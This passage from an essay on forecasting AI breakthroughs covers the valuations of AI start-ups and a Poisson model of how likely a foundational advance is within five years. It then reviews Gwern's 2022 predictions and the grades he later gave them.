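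The record of companies founded on new ideas is too short to show which explanation is right. Sutskever said Safe Superintelligence had turned down an offer from Meta while raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. His co-founder then left for Meta, the only person from the company to do so. When Patel interviewed Sutskever, the company was doing research and had no product. Sutskever reported "quite good progress" but gave no results. Sakana AI's continuous thought machine impressed reviewers but has not displaced the transformer.

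Investors have clearly been willing to pay for the possibility of a new idea, but a high valuation reflects their hopes and the founders' reputation. Judged by published methods, DeepSeek has done best. Huxiu estimates that the company is worth about 75 times its annual revenue of 6.7 billion yuan, and that nearly all of that value depends on its next model. But DeepSeek built its reputation by improving the established architecture, so its success doesn't show that a small company can replace that architecture.

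### If breakthroughs arrive at random

Breakthroughs may be too irregular for any of these explanations to predict. The simplest model of random arrivals is a Poisson process, in which an event is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. If advances arrive at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

To choose r, someone has to decide what counts. Since AlexNet in 2012, there have been arguably two foundational advances, the transformer and reasoning models. Adding attention and residual networks makes four. Two advances in 14 years give r = 2/14, or about 0.14, and over the next five years

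P = 1 − e^(−0.14 × 5) ≈ 51%

The same formula shows how the answer changes if research effort over those five years is four times its past average. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Past advances | Assumption about the next five years | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in 14 years | Same rate as before | 0.14 | 51% |
| Four in 14 years | Same rate as before | 0.29 | 76% |
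| Two in 14 years | Fourfold effort, and arrivals rise in proportion | 0.57 | 94% |
| Two in 14 years | Fourfold effort, but half of the growth is lost to duplication and harder problems | 0.29 | 76% |
| Two in 14 years | Fourfold effort, but the share spent on unusual ideas falls to a quarter | 0.14 | 51% |

In the fourth row, the rate rises with the square root of effort, so four times the effort only doubles it.

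Effort has a different measure under each explanation. If compute produces breakthroughs, effort means experiment compute, which has grown far more than fourfold since the 2010s. If talent does, effort means the number of researchers with exceptional judgement, which has probably grown much less. The last row quantifies Llion Jones's complaint. If a field grows fourfold but also becomes four times as conformist, it is no more likely than before to find the next transformer.

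Even without these complications, two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.017 to 0.52 a year, so the five-year chance could be anywhere from 8% to 92%. A forecaster who says 51% and one who says 80% may therefore agree about the evidence.

The model also implies that an advance is never overdue. If r is 0.14, the chance of one in the next five years is 51% whether the last came nine years ago or last month. Real advances may cluster. Attention, residual networks and the transformer all appeared between 2014 and 2017, perhaps because GPUs had recently become good enough. The next advance on the list came seven years later. But with only four events, such a cluster can easily occur by chance.

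### One forecaster's record

Forecasts from before the last few surprises suggest how much a careful observer could have known. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in mid-2022, records what he expected from the next two years. He later added grades, some as late as 2025.

| Prediction in 2022 | Gwern's later grade |
|---|---|
| Neural networks will start to take over the analysis of data in tables | Largely true |
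| Someone will get around to generating music | Two companies, Suno and Udio, did, and "got sued" |
| Continual learning will come naturally from scale | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |
| The largest vision models will stop being fooled by deliberately altered images | Not yet proven, and researchers have mostly stopped working on it |
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | The most important mistake |
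| At least one shift will take everyone by surprise | It did, with ChatGPT |

He did best where existing methods only had to improve or be applied to a new kind of data. Two years before OpenAI presented o1, he also noted that letting a model reason in text before answering already produced striking gains and could be taken much further.

Gwern's worst mistake was about how people would behave. ChatGPT was a modest improvement on a model OpenAI already had, with a more convenient website, and nobody at OpenAI or elsewhere foresaw its popularity. That popularity frightened Google into merging its two AI laboratories and setting DeepMind to work on a competitor. According to Gwern, this ended work on the successor to Gato, a single network for many different tasks, which was one of the projects he had the highest hopes for. Google had the compute and the idea to continue, but it changed its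 priorities.

He also wrote that China was "overrated probably". He hasn't graded that guess, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI count heavily against it.

Gwern chose which predictions to grade and graded them himself, so his record may look better than it was. But *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, another person's assessment of a 2021 forecast, gives a similar impression. The forecast's specific technical claims held up better than its claims about society, and it underestimated AI systems.

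Gwern's best example of a surprising architecture is the diffusion model, which became the standard way to generate images soon after June 2020. He hadn't seen anyone explain, even afterwards, why people should have expected it. He also attributed much of the timing of advances to chance. He wrote that only a few people can put all the pieces of a project together and finish it, and any of them may leave for a start-up, fall ill or miss a small programming error that ruins the result. He concluded that most of the advances imagined by people in the field will happen within 10 to 20 years, but that most won't happen within two.
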